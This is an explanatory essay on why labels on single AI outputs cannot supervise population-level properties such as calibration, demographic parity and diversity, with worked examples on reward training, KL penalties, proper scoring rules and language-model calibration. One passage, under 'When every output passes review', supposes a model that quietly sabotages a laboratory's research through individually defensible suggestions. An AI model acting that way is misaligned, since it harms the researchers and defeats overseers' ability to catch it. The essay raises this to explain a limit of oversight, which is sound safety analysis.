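# Supervising properties of a whole population of AI outputs with labels on single cases

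## Why can a label on one output not express a property of many?

Developers train modern AI systems in large part by having an overseer, either a person or another AI model, judge their outputs. The overseer marks an answer as good or bad, and a training procedure then makes similar answers more or less likely. A single label is a mark on one output, or on one pair of outputs, from an overseer who does not see the rest. Such labels suit faults that a reader can find in the text itself, such as a wrong sum or an insult. But people also want AI systems to have properties that no single output can have or lack. For example, they want the events a system calls 70% likely to happen about 70% of the time, or its stories to feature women about as often as men.

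*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) makes this distinction precise. It uses a feature φ(y) that equals 1 if the output y has some trait and 0 if it does not, and averages φ over everything the model writes. An average of 1.0 for "is about sport" requires every output to be about sport, so this is a pointwise property, which each output has or lacks by itself. An average of 0.5 for "mentions a female character" is a distributional property, because φ is either 0 or 1 for any one output and only the average over many can be 0.5.

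### Three cases in numbers

Suppose two weather services each forecast a 70% chance of rain on 100 days. It rains on 70 of those days for service A and on 50 for service B. A rainy day from either service has the same record, "70%, rain". An overseer who marks forecasts by whether the event happened marks both as right, and one who measures the distance between forecast and outcome gives both 0.3. Service B's fault is that it rained on 20 fewer days than its forecasts implied, which can't be seen from the record of one rainy day.

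Khalifa and colleagues worked with a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that had been further trained on Wikipedia biographies. Only about 7% of the biographies it wrote were of women, so a batch of 1,000 would contain roughly 70 women and 930 men. An overseer shown one of the 930 would see fluent prose and a plausible life. A model that wrote about men and women equally often could have produced the same biography, so an overseer who marked it as a fault would also have to mark half of that model's biographies as faults. The biography is also weak evidence of skew, since the skewed model is less than twice as likely as the even one to write about a man (0.93 against 0.50).

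Suppose a thousand people ask a model for a poem about autumn, and all of them get the same good poem with a few words changed. A grader gives each copy nine out of ten. A model that wrote a thousand different poems of equal quality would get the same grades. Something very close to this happened in one of Khalifa and colleagues' comparison runs. The model was trained to produce text that a classifier would mark as very positive, and all 10,000 of its samples were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism, each with the full score of 1.

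### How judgements become training

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output y. Researchers call the model a *policy* when they treat it as a distribution π(y|x) that can be sampled. Training lowers a number called a *loss*, such as the error of a prediction, or raises a number called a *reward*.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe for preference training. Developers start with a base model, which has only been trained to predict text, and use examples to teach it to answer questions. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and say which is better. A second network, the *reward model*, learns from these comparisons to score any answer. Finally, the model being trained, called the *policy*, writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring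 ones more likely. For mathematics or code, a program that checks the answer can replace the reward model. Either way, the score is a function r(x, y) of one prompt x and one answer y, so it can't take the policy's other answers into account.

A common algorithm for the last step is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It samples several outputs for the same prompt and turns each one's reward into an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training should raise or lower the probability of that output. *Tricks or Traps?* (2025) defines the advantage as the output's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four outputs earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

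GRPO processes outputs in groups, but as it stands it cannot detect distributional faults, because the scorer rewards each output separately and the group only provides a baseline for those rewards. Scoring the whole group does not help by itself. Suppose one of eight biographies is about a woman, and the overseer gives each of the eight a score of −0.375, the group's distance from an even split. The mean is then also −0.375, so every advantage is zero. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) prove in *Sample What You Say* that this always happens when all members of a group share one score.

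### Calibration, parity and diversity as formulas

A forecaster has *calibration* when, among all events to which it gives probability p, a fraction p happen:

$$P(\text{event happens} \mid \text{stated probability} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The usual measure of departure from this is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Sort N forecasts into bins of similar confidence. For each bin b, which holds n_b forecasts, compare the average stated probability, conf(b), with the fraction that came true, acc(b):

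$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

Service B made 100 forecasts at 70%, and it rained on 50 of those days, so its ECE is 0.20. If it also made 300 forecasts at 90%, and 270 of them came true, its ECE would fall to 0.05.

Applied to a single forecast the formula goes wrong. One "70%" followed by rain gives a gap of 0.30, and a perfectly calibrated service gets the same gap. An overseer who used that gap as a loss would even teach overconfidence: when the true chance of rain is 70%, the expected gap is 0.42 for a forecaster who says 70% and 0.30 for one who says 100%. (Squaring the gap removes this defect, because the squared gap is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probability. So a fixed rule for single forecasts can sometimes teach calibration, although no one mark reveals whether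 the forecaster has it.)

*Demographic parity* concerns decisions about people. It holds when a system makes a given decision equally often in every group:

$$P(\text{approve} \mid \text{group } A) = P(\text{approve} \mid \text{group } B).$$

A lender that approves 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from the other has a parity gap of 0.30.

*Diversity* is how far repeated outputs for the same prompt differ from one another. One common measure is the average distance d between two independent samples:

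$$D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\bigl[d(y, y')\bigr].$$

If d is 1 for different outputs and 0 for identical ones, D is the probability that two draws differ, which equals 1 − Σ π(y)². D is 0 for a model that always writes the same poem and 0.999 for a model that picks evenly among a thousand. The result depends heavily on the choice of d, since this crude version counts near-copies as fully different.

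These properties describe two kinds of population. Calibration and parity are measured across many inputs, perhaps with one output for each, so a model that always gives the same answer to a given question can satisfy both. Diversity, and proportions such as the share of women among biographies, are measured across many samples from one prompt, so a model that always gives the same answer to that prompt has no diversity.

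### Why a fixed reward pushes to an extreme

For one prompt, if each output y has a fixed reward r(y), the expected reward of a policy is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y).$$

Each probability appears once, multiplied by a constant, so J is linear in the probabilities. Suppose output a has reward 1.0 and output b has reward 0.8. Moving one percentage point of probability from b to a raises J by 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. The gain is the same whether a started with 5% or 95%, so moving more probability from b to a always raises J. J therefore reaches its maximum only when b, and every other output below the top score, has zero probability.

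If exactly one output has the top score, the best policy produces it every time. If several outputs tie for the top score, all mixtures of them are equally good. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) proves that, for the choice of a single next word, the objective is linear and some deterministic policy is optimal. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works through the tied case, which arises whenever a checker gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to the rest. A policy that always repeats one correct answer then scores as well as one that keeps the whole range of correct answers.

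For the biographies, let s be the share of women, and let r_f and r_m be the rewards for a woman's and a man's life. Then

$$J = r_m + s\,(r_f - r_m),$$

which is a straight line in s. A line that slopes has its highest point at one end. With a reward of 1 for women and 0 for men, J equals the share itself: it rises from 0.07 to 0.50 as the share climbs from 7% to 50%, and goes on rising at the same rate until the share reaches 100%, which is where it ends up. With equal rewards the line is flat and the share has no reason to leave 7%. No pair of numbers puts the peak at 50%.

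Better labels would not prevent this collapse. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that even if the reward captures human preferences exactly and the search overlooks nothing, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring text. They acknowledge that for a translation or a summary, one may want only the single best output. The same is true of a forecast. If the score is a proper scoring rule and the true chance is 70%, the top-scoring output is "70%", and one wants a policy that always gives that output. The collapse is a problem when the target is itself a mixture of outputs.

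Scoring several outputs together is not enough; the score must also depend on the mix of outputs. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) note in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that if a set of samples earns the reward of its best member, and the reward function is fixed, some deterministic policy is still optimal.

"No reason to leave 7%" describes the optimum, but training can still favour one kind of output on the way there. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, treat training as smooth uphill movement on J and find that the log of the ratio between two outputs' probabilities changes at the rate p₁a₁ − p₂a₂, where p is an output's current probability and a its advantage. Suppose that 60% of a model's biographies are well-written lives of men, 10% are well-written lives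 of women, and 30% are badly written, with reward 1 for good writing and 0 for bad. Both good kinds have the same advantage, 0.3, but the log-ratio of men to women grows at 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.15 per unit of training time, because the more common kind is reinforced more often. The drift slows as the bad writing disappears, and there would be none if every output had the same reward. Rewarding two kinds of output equally therefore doesn't hold their shares in place or move them towards a target.

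Expected reward is also additive across inputs. For a set of loan applicants, it is a sum with one term per applicant, so the best decision on each doesn't depend on the decisions on the others. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B would repay, and the overseer marks each approval as right if the applicant repays. A policy that earns full marks approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B. Each mark depends on only one applicant, so no mark reflects the gap between the groups, whether or not that gap is unjust.

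### What a penalty for leaving the starting model changes

In practice developers rarely maximise reward alone. Preference training commonly subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀, in proportion to the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

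The number β sets the strength of the penalty. This objective is curved, and its optimum is a mixture in which π*(y) is proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β). The straight-line argument therefore needs a qualification.

It does not rescue the single label, though. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive what the formula implies for any two outputs. If their rewards are equal, their ratio at the optimum is exactly the ratio in the starting model, whatever the value of β. Dymetman's toy example shows the effect: a base model gives three valid outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and as β shrinks the optimum approaches 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, the same proportions scaled up to fill the space. For two outputs to end up equally likely, the rarer one needs a bonus of

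$$r_f - r_m = \beta \log \frac{\pi_0(m)}{\pi_0(f)}.$$

If we treat the two kinds of biography as two outputs and set β = 0.1, a model that starts at 7% women needs a bonus of 0.1 × log(93/7), or about 0.259, to finish at 50%. The same bonus would take a model that starts at 20% to 77%, and one that starts at 50% to 93%. The correct score for a woman's biography therefore depends on the share the model was already writing, which an overseer cannot see by looking at one biography.

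The bonus also has to be set more precisely than anyone grades prose. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a commonly used setting. At that strength, the right bonus for the 7% model is about 0.0026, and a bonus 0.001 too high raises the final share from 50% to 73%.

Comparing pairs has the same problem. In a standard reward model, the chance of preferring the first answer to the second is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are their rewards. Suppose an overseer wants an even split and, shown a woman's life and a man's life of equal quality, picks the woman half the time. The two lives then get equal rewards, which leaves the share of women at 7%. With β = 1, the overseer would have to pick the woman in 93% of pairs to get an even split, or in 80% of pairs if the model had started at 20%.

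Why does the penalty make a mixture possible at all? Korbak and colleagues rewrite the penalised objective as an ordinary expected reward with a modified score:

$$r'(y) = r(y) + \beta\,\bigl(\log \pi_0(y) - \log \pi(y)\bigr).$$

The last term contains π, the policy's current probabilities, so the score of an output falls as the output becomes more common. For the 7% model with the 0.259 bonus and β = 0.1, the modified scores are as follows.

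| Current share of women | Score of a woman's life | Score of a man's life |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.259 | 0.000 |
| 50% | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| 80% | 0.015 | 0.154 |

A woman's biography scores higher when fewer than half of the biographies are about women, and a man's scores higher when more than half are. At 50% the two score the same, so the share settles there. The text being scored is the same in every row. Only the penalty, not the overseer's label, brings information about the population into the score.

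### When every output passes review

More reviewing of the same kind therefore does not help an overseer. An overseer can read all 1,000 biographies, or all 1,000 poems, and accurately judge each one "fine" on its own, while the fault in the set remains.

This is a problem of quality when the result is bias or monotony, but it becomes a problem of safety if an AI system has aims of its own and many acceptable answers to choose from. Consider a model that advises a laboratory each week on which experiment to run next, where ten different suggestions would be defensible. If it always picks one that steers the work away from a particular hypothesis, it can sabotage the research over a year even though each suggestion is defensible when reviewed alone. The reward does not discourage this, because all ten suggestions earn the same score however the model chooses among them. A rule against the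 favoured suggestion would not fix the problem, since in some weeks that suggestion is the right one. The overseer would need to know how often the model had already made it.

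## Which distributional properties can single labels still teach?

An overseer can supervise some distributional properties without knowing what else the model has produced. The main one is calibration, which a proper scoring rule can teach one forecast at a time.

### The Brier score

The best-known rule of this kind is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared gap (p − y)² between the forecast p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is

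$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecast has no effect on the last term, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q. Every other forecast therefore has a worse expected score, which makes the Brier score *strictly proper*, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) calculates that a forecast 0.1 away from the true probability worsens the expected score by only 0.01.

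With a true chance of rain of 0.7, three possible forecasts score as follows.

| Forecast | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

A forecast of 0.9 scores better than the true probability on wet days, and a forecast of 0.5 scores better on dry days. The true probability has the best score of the three only on average, so a single score is a poor way to judge a forecast, but a sum of such scores can be a good training signal.

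The sum also shows the fault in service B, which forecast 70% on 100 days and saw rain on 50. Its average score is 0.29. Forecasting 50% on those days would have given an average of 0.25, and the difference of 0.04 is the square of its 20-point calibration error. Training on these scores would therefore pull its forecasts down towards 50%. A fixed score works here because the best forecast for Tuesday depends only on Tuesday's chance of rain, not on the service's other forecasts, whereas the best choice for the next biography of a man or woman depended on the other biographies.

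Using the calibration error as the score works less well. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives an example in which the expected calibration error (ECE) of a forecaster who always says 50% shrinks towards zero as the days accumulate, while a forecaster who reports the true chance every day has an ECE of at least 1/3. This can happen when the true chance is different every day, always lies between 1/3 and 2/3, and averages 1/2. Each truthful forecast then has its own bin and is at least 1/3 away from the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Some measures avoid this defect, but *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that when forecasts are made one after another, no measure can be exactly truthful and also meet two basic requirements (roughly, that it is low for correct forecasts and high for badly miscalibrated ones).

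### Elicitable properties

The Brier score is one case of a wider pattern. Let L(r, y) be a loss computed from a report r and a single outcome y. A property Γ of a distribution P is *elicitable* if, for some such loss, the true value of the property is the report with the lowest expected loss:

$$\Gamma(P) = \arg\min_r \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\bigl[L(r, y)\bigr].$$

Squared loss elicits the mean, which covers the chance of rain because a probability is the mean of an outcome coded as 0 or 1. The absolute gap |r − y| elicits the median. Other quantiles need a loss that penalizes errors in one direction more than the other. For example, a courier who wants to quote a delivery time that 90% of parcels will meet can use a penalty of 0.9 for each hour a parcel is late and 0.1 for each hour it is early. If 20% of parcels are late, lengthening the quote slightly lowers the average penalty for late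 parcels by 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 per hour added and raises the average penalty for early ones by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the total loss falls. The two rates are equal, and the loss is lowest, when exactly 10% of parcels are late.

An *identification function* V(r, y) expresses this balance. Its expected value is zero if and only if r is the true value of the property. For the mean, V is r − y. For the courier, V is 0.1 when a parcel is on time and −0.9 when it is late. Where the loss is smooth, V is its slope in r. A single outcome gives only a rough indication of whether to raise or lower r, but the average over many outcomes gives the right direction.

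No loss on single cases elicits the variance. Consider one quantity that is always 0 and another that is always 1. Both have variance 0, but if a fair coin decides which one we observe, the variance is 1/4. If some loss did elicit the variance, reporting 0 would have the lowest expected loss for each constant quantity. The expected loss for the coin-toss mixture is the average of those two expected losses, so 0 would also be the best report for the mixture, but its true variance is 1/4. *The Scope of Multicalibration* (Noarov and Roth, 2023) traces the general argument to a 1985 result by Osband, which says that if two distributions share the value of an elicitable property, every mixture of them must share it too. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) shows that variance fails this test whenever two distributions have the same variance and different means. Passing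 the test is not enough to make a property elicitable. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (Frongillo and Kash, 2015) notes that the mode, or most common value, passes but is not elicitable.

Single labels can't teach diversity, for the same reason they can't teach variance. A model that always writes poem A has a diversity of 0, and so does one that always writes poem B, but a model that writes each half the time has a diversity of 0.5.

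One remedy is to ask for more numbers. The variance equals the mean of y² minus the square of the mean of y, and both means are elicitable. In the coin example they are both 1/2, so the variance is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. Frongillo and Kash show that two reports are enough for variance in general. Diversity requires many more. In *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017) prove that with one draw at a time, finding the chance that two draws match takes nearly as many reports as there are possible outputs. For a model that chooses among a thousand poems, that means 999 numbers, which is in effect the whole distribution.

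They also show that one number is enough if the loss can use two independent draws. The mean of half the squared difference between two draws, ½(y₁ − y₂)², is the variance. In the coin example, this quantity is 1/2 when the draws differ, which happens half the time, and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1/4. Likewise, an overseer who marks random pairs of poems as "same" or "different" collects enough information to measure diversity. Marking which poem is *better*, as in ordinary preference training, does not provide that information.

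Elicitability is about reporting a number, though, not producing outputs that match it. The share of women among a model's biographies is a mean, so labels on single biographies are enough to train a second model to predict it, even though they cannot make the first model write about women half the time.

### Calibration within many groups

Calibration can hide errors that cancel out. A service might forecast 70% on 100 coastal days and 100 inland days, with rain on 80 of the coastal days and 60 of the inland ones. It rained on 140 of the 200 days, so the service is calibrated overall, but its forecasts are ten points too low on the coast and ten too high inland. *Multicalibration* requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many groups G, which may overlap (coastal days, winter days, Mondays):

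$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid f(x) = v,\ x \in G\,] = v \quad \text{for every forecast } v \text{ and group } G.$$

The same demand makes sense for medians or any other property. For medians, the outcomes should have a median of v among the cases in a group for which the model reports v. Noarov and Roth prove that a property can be multicalibrated if and only if it is elicitable, under conditions they describe as mild. They assume that the property varies continuously with the distribution and is not constant over any small neighbourhood of distributions, that outcomes have bounded densities, and that the data may include cases with only two kinds of input.

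A calibration test for variance is useless as a target, because even a perfect predictor can fail it. Suppose the outcome is always 0 for one kind of input and always 1 for the other, and the two kinds are equally common. A perfect predictor reports a variance of 0 for both. To run the test, we pool all the cases with a report of 0, and their outcomes have a variance of 1/4.

For elicitable properties, Noarov and Roth give an algorithm that uses labels on single cases but chooses each correction from an average over a group. It averages the identification function within each combination of a group and a reported value, and finds the combination whose average, weighted by how common the combination is, is furthest from zero. It then moves all the reports in that combination to the best available value and repeats the search. In the weather example, it would raise the coastal forecasts to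 80% and lower the inland ones to 60%, which cuts the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.20. The process must end because each correction lowers the expected loss by at least a fixed amount, and the loss cannot fall below that of the true predictor.

Variance can be calibrated with single labels if the mean is calibrated with it. Once the mean m is known, the variance is the mean of (y − m)², and Noarov and Roth give a second algorithm that calibrates such pairs of properties together. The algorithm also covers expected shortfall, the average size of the worst financial losses, which can be multicalibrated jointly with a quantile but not alone.

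*Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses a harder setting, where an adversary picks the outcomes one round at a time, and uses a stricter standard. Ordinary multicalibration error sums each group's error over all reported values and counts only the worst group's total. *Swap multicalibration* takes the worst group separately for each reported value, so if the 70% forecasts are worst on the coast and the 30% forecasts are worst in winter, both errors count in full. With a suitable learning algorithm as a subroutine, the paper's method keeps the total squared error over T rounds to roughly T^(1/3). Earlier efficient methods for similarly broad collections of groups reached T^(3/4), and only for means and quantiles. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the totals are about 100 for the new method and 32,000 for the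 earlier ones.

An alternative to testing groups is to measure how much loss a forecaster would have saved by consistently replacing each reported value with another. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) uses this measure for elicitable properties. The measure also explains when ordinary training produces calibration.

### When ordinary training gives calibration

Most developers minimise a proper loss rather than run a multicalibration algorithm. The loss is often *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome. Of all possible predictors, the one that reports the true probability for every input has the lowest expected loss, and it is calibrated. But a real model can represent only some predictors, and the best of those may be far from the true probabilities.

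Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that minimising a proper loss does not in general give calibration, and they identify the condition under which it does. They describe the view that it always does as a folk belief. The user guide of scikit-learn, a popular software library, made this claim about logistic regression.

The condition concerns adjustments to the finished forecasts. An adjustment κ replaces each forecast v with κ(v) and ignores the input: "whenever the model says 70%, say 50%", for instance. For any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment lowers its expected loss. The proof is short:

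- If the predictor is calibrated, then among the cases with forecast v the event happens with probability v. A proper loss is lowest there when the forecast is v, so replacing v with κ(v) cannot help. This holds for every v and therefore for the average.
- If the predictor is not calibrated, then for some forecasts v the event happens at a different rate. Let κ(v) be the actual rate. Because the loss is strictly proper, it falls on those cases and stays the same on the rest.

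Calibration therefore doesn't require a good model. A weather service that gives the long-run average chance of rain every day is calibrated, and changing that number wouldn't lower its loss. The result also suggests that decision trees should be calibrated. A tree sorts cases into leaves and gives each leaf a forecast, so training can make any adjustment to the forecasts by changing the numbers on the leaves.

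A neural network cannot easily represent every abrupt adjustment, and nobody expects it to be perfectly calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues therefore prove an approximate version, which allows only gradual adjustments of the form κ(v) = v + η(v), where η changes by no more than v does. The *post-processing gap* is the most that such an adjustment can take off the expected squared loss:

$$\text{pGap}(f) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - f(x))^2\bigr] - \min_{\kappa}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - \kappa(f(x)))^2\bigr].$$

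They measure miscalibration with the *smooth calibration error*,

$$\text{smCE}(f) = \max_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - f(x))\,\eta(f(x))\bigr],$$

where η gives each forecast a weight between −1 and 1, and nearby forecasts must have similar weights. The best weights are positive where forecasts are too low and negative where they are too high.

The requirement of similar weights prevents a tiny change in forecasts from causing a large change in the measured error, which can happen with ECE. Suppose half of all days are certain to be dry, half are certain to be wet, and a service forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day. Its ECE is 0. If it changes its forecasts to 49.9% on the dry days and 50.1% on the wet ones, they become slightly more informative, but its ECE rises to 0.499 if each value has its own bin. Its smooth calibration error rises only to about 0.0005.

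The two quantities bound each other:

$$\text{smCE}(f)^2 \;\le\; \text{pGap}(f) \;\le\; 2\,\text{smCE}(f).$$

Both bounds follow from expanding the square, which shows that an adjustment by η lowers the expected loss by 2E[(y − f)η] − E[η²]. The first term is at most 2·smCE and the second can only reduce the saving, which gives the upper bound. The lower bound comes from adjusting the forecasts by βη, where β is the smooth calibration error and η is the adjustment that attains it. This saves 2β² − β²E[η²], which is at least β² because η² never exceeds 1. (If an adjusted forecast falls outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it to the nearest end only helps.) Service B meets the lower bound exactly, with a smooth calibration error of 0.2 and a gap of 0.04.

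A similar bound holds for cross-entropy if the adjustments act on the *logit*, log(p/(1 − p)), the number a network usually converts to a probability in its last step. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the link between adjustments and calibration from yes-or-no outcomes to many classes.

### A case where logistic regression fails

Logistic regression with one input x makes the logit a straight line in x. Błasiok and colleagues test it on two equally common classes. For class 0, x is uniform between −3 and 1, and for class 1 it is uniform between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, where the classes overlap, and 1 when x is above 1.

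Logistic regression can only fit an S-shaped curve to this staircase. The curve passes through 0.5 at x = 0 by symmetry, and cross-entropy is lowest when the logit has a slope of about 1.45.

| x | True chance of class 1 | Logistic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 |

Across the overlap, which contains half of all cases, the forecasts run from 0.19 to 0.81 while the true chance stays at 0.5. This is the best that logistic regression can do on a proper loss, even with unlimited data. A flatter curve would be closer to the truth in the middle, but the added loss at the two ends would outweigh that gain. The constant forecast of 0.5 is also a logistic curve and is perfectly calibrated, but its average cross-entropy is 0.69, against about 0.42 for the fitted curve. Replacing every forecast between 0.19 and 0.81 with 0.5, and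 the others with 0 or 1, would lower the loss to about 0.35. Training a logistic regression cannot produce these forecasts because they do not follow a logistic curve.

Deep networks are more flexible, since a few extra layers can compute a gradual adjustment to their predictions. Błasiok and colleagues prove a guarantee for training that minimises squared loss plus λ times a measure of the model's complexity. If the family of models contains every adjusted version of its members, and an adjustment adds at most 1 to the complexity, then the trained predictor has a post-processing gap of at most λ and a smooth calibration error of at most √λ. With λ = 0.01, the calibration error is at most 0.1. They offer this as a plausible but unproven explanation of why large networks, including language models, are often calibrated. An earlier generation of image classifiers fitted small training sets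 almost perfectly but was poorly calibrated on new images. This is consistent with the explanation, because calibration on new cases requires that no adjustment lower the loss on those cases, and a low training loss doesn't ensure that.

Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, prove a counterpart for finite training sets and a standard penalty on the size of the fitted function. They also show that the assumption about adjusted versions is demanding for kernel methods, which build predictions from similarities between data points. The Laplace kernel, a common measure of similarity, meets the assumption with one input variable but not with several, and the Gaussian kernel never meets it. A guarantee still holds in those cases, but the error shrinks more slowly as data accumulate.

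Forecasts with a small smooth calibration error can still mislead someone who acts on a sharp threshold. Suppose a service forecasts a 49% chance of rain on days when it rains and a 51% chance on days when it doesn't. Its smooth calibration error is only about 0.005, yet a person who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 50% is wrong every day, and would be right every day if the service swapped its two forecasts. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that such cases exist however small the error is, and that adding a little random noise to the forecasts restores a weaker guarantee.

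### Why parity is different

Calibration compares a model's forecasts with outcomes, but demographic parity restricts only the model's outputs. For scores, it requires the same average in every group. In lending, for example, it doesn't depend on who repays, so the labels contain no true value that a loss could train the model to report. When the groups' average outcomes differ, making the model more accurate violates parity by an amount closer to the full difference.

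In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) prove an upper bound on a predictor's calibration gap within groups and a lower bound on its departure from parity. For squared loss, the average calibration gap is at most four times the square root of the predictor's excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds that of the best predictor that can also see group membership. An excess of 0.0001 limits the gap to 0.04. For parity, consider the lender whose two equal groups would repay at rates of 60% and 30%, each 15 points from the overall rate of 45%. The groups' average scores must differ from the overall average by at least 0.15, minus an amount that shrinks to zero as the excess loss does. Giving everyone a score of 0.45 would satisfy parity, but the expected Brier score would be 0.0225 worse than if each group received its own rate.

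They also trained logistic regression to predict which of 48,842 people in a public dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. The scores were close to calibrated for both sexes and across racial groups, even when the model did not use sex or race. More training data reduced the differences between groups in how often people with a given score earned more than $50,000. It did not reduce the difference in average score between people from different groups who had the same actual outcome, a disparity related to parity.

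## Are language models calibrated, and does calibration training carry over to new tasks?

A base model is trained to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using cross-entropy loss, which is proper. That is some reason to expect calibrated probabilities for the next token, but a weaker reason to expect calibrated confidence that a whole answer is right. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and its confidence in Paris is the total probability of all such wordings.

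### Reading confidence from repeated answers

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* estimates this total by sampling. The Apple researchers ask a model the same question 50 times and group the answers that mean the same thing. For most of the math questions, a program extracts and compares the final answers. For the rest, a second language model reduces each response to a short answer and decides which ones match. The model's prediction is the answer in the largest group, and its confidence is that group's share of the samples. For example, if the model is asked when a bridge opened and 35 of its 50 answers are 1932, 10 are 1931 and 5 are other years, its prediction is 1932 with a confidence of 70%.

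Confidence in this sense is a distributional property, because none of the 50 answers has it on its own. Base models still seem to acquire it from training on single texts. The researchers' explanation starts from the result that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment to its finished forecasts lowers its loss.

Suppose a base model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. It could lower its loss by making every wording of its favourite answer a little less likely on those questions, so that their combined share fell from 70% to 60%. The expected saving per question would be

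$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023.$$

A language model cannot adjust a whole answer at once, though. It has to start with the first token, before the answer exists. The researchers work out how: multiply the probability of each candidate token by

$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g$$

and rescale the results to add up to 1. Here e^τ is the factor that the adjustment applies to the favourite answer (0.64 in the example), and g is the chance that the model will end up giving that answer if it writes this token next. If the favourite answer is Paris, the opening token "Paris" has g = 1 and a factor of 0.64. "Rome" has g = 0 and a factor of 1. "The" might lead to Paris 70% of the time, which gives it a factor of 0.75. After rescaling, "Paris" has lost a seventh of its probability, "Rome" has gained a third, and "The" is where it was.

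The adjustment is easy for a model that can predict g, even at the very start. The model needs to predict only how often it would give each answer, not which answer is right. The remaining step is the conjecture that ordinary training makes every easy improvement. The researchers prove weaker versions of this conjecture, and they expect it to hold only for questions that resemble the training text. For instance, they would not be surprised by poor calibration on questions about popular misconceptions.

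### What 650 tests found

The theory predicts calibration for base models that answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after preference training or reinforcement learning, whose rewards are generally not proper losses. It also predicts miscalibration for *chain-of-thought* answers, in which the model writes out its reasoning first, because a model often can't predict the result of a long calculation before writing it out.

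To test this, the researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on base and instruction-tuned open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets (GSM8K, at school level, and OpenMathInstruct, mostly at competition level) and two factual datasets (TriviaQA and the deliberately hard SimpleQA). Models answered in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or, for mathematics, with a chain of thought.

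Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. The more accurate base models were no better calibrated than the others. On competition mathematics, the base version of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, had smoothed calibration errors of 0.024 and 0.030 in these two styles. The errors ranged from 0.15 to 0.95 in the other four settings (the base model with a chain of thought, and the instruction-tuned model in all three styles). For Qwen3-4B, the errors were 0.017 and 0.018 in the first two settings and 0.10 to 0.94 in the other four.

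An error of 0.95 means that almost all the samples agreed on an answer and that the pipeline almost always marked it wrong. An error that large may have as much to do with answer formats as with confidence. But we should expect overconfidence after reward training, because a fixed reward drives the model towards its top-scoring answer. All 50 samples then agree, whether that answer has a 90% or a 40% chance of being right.

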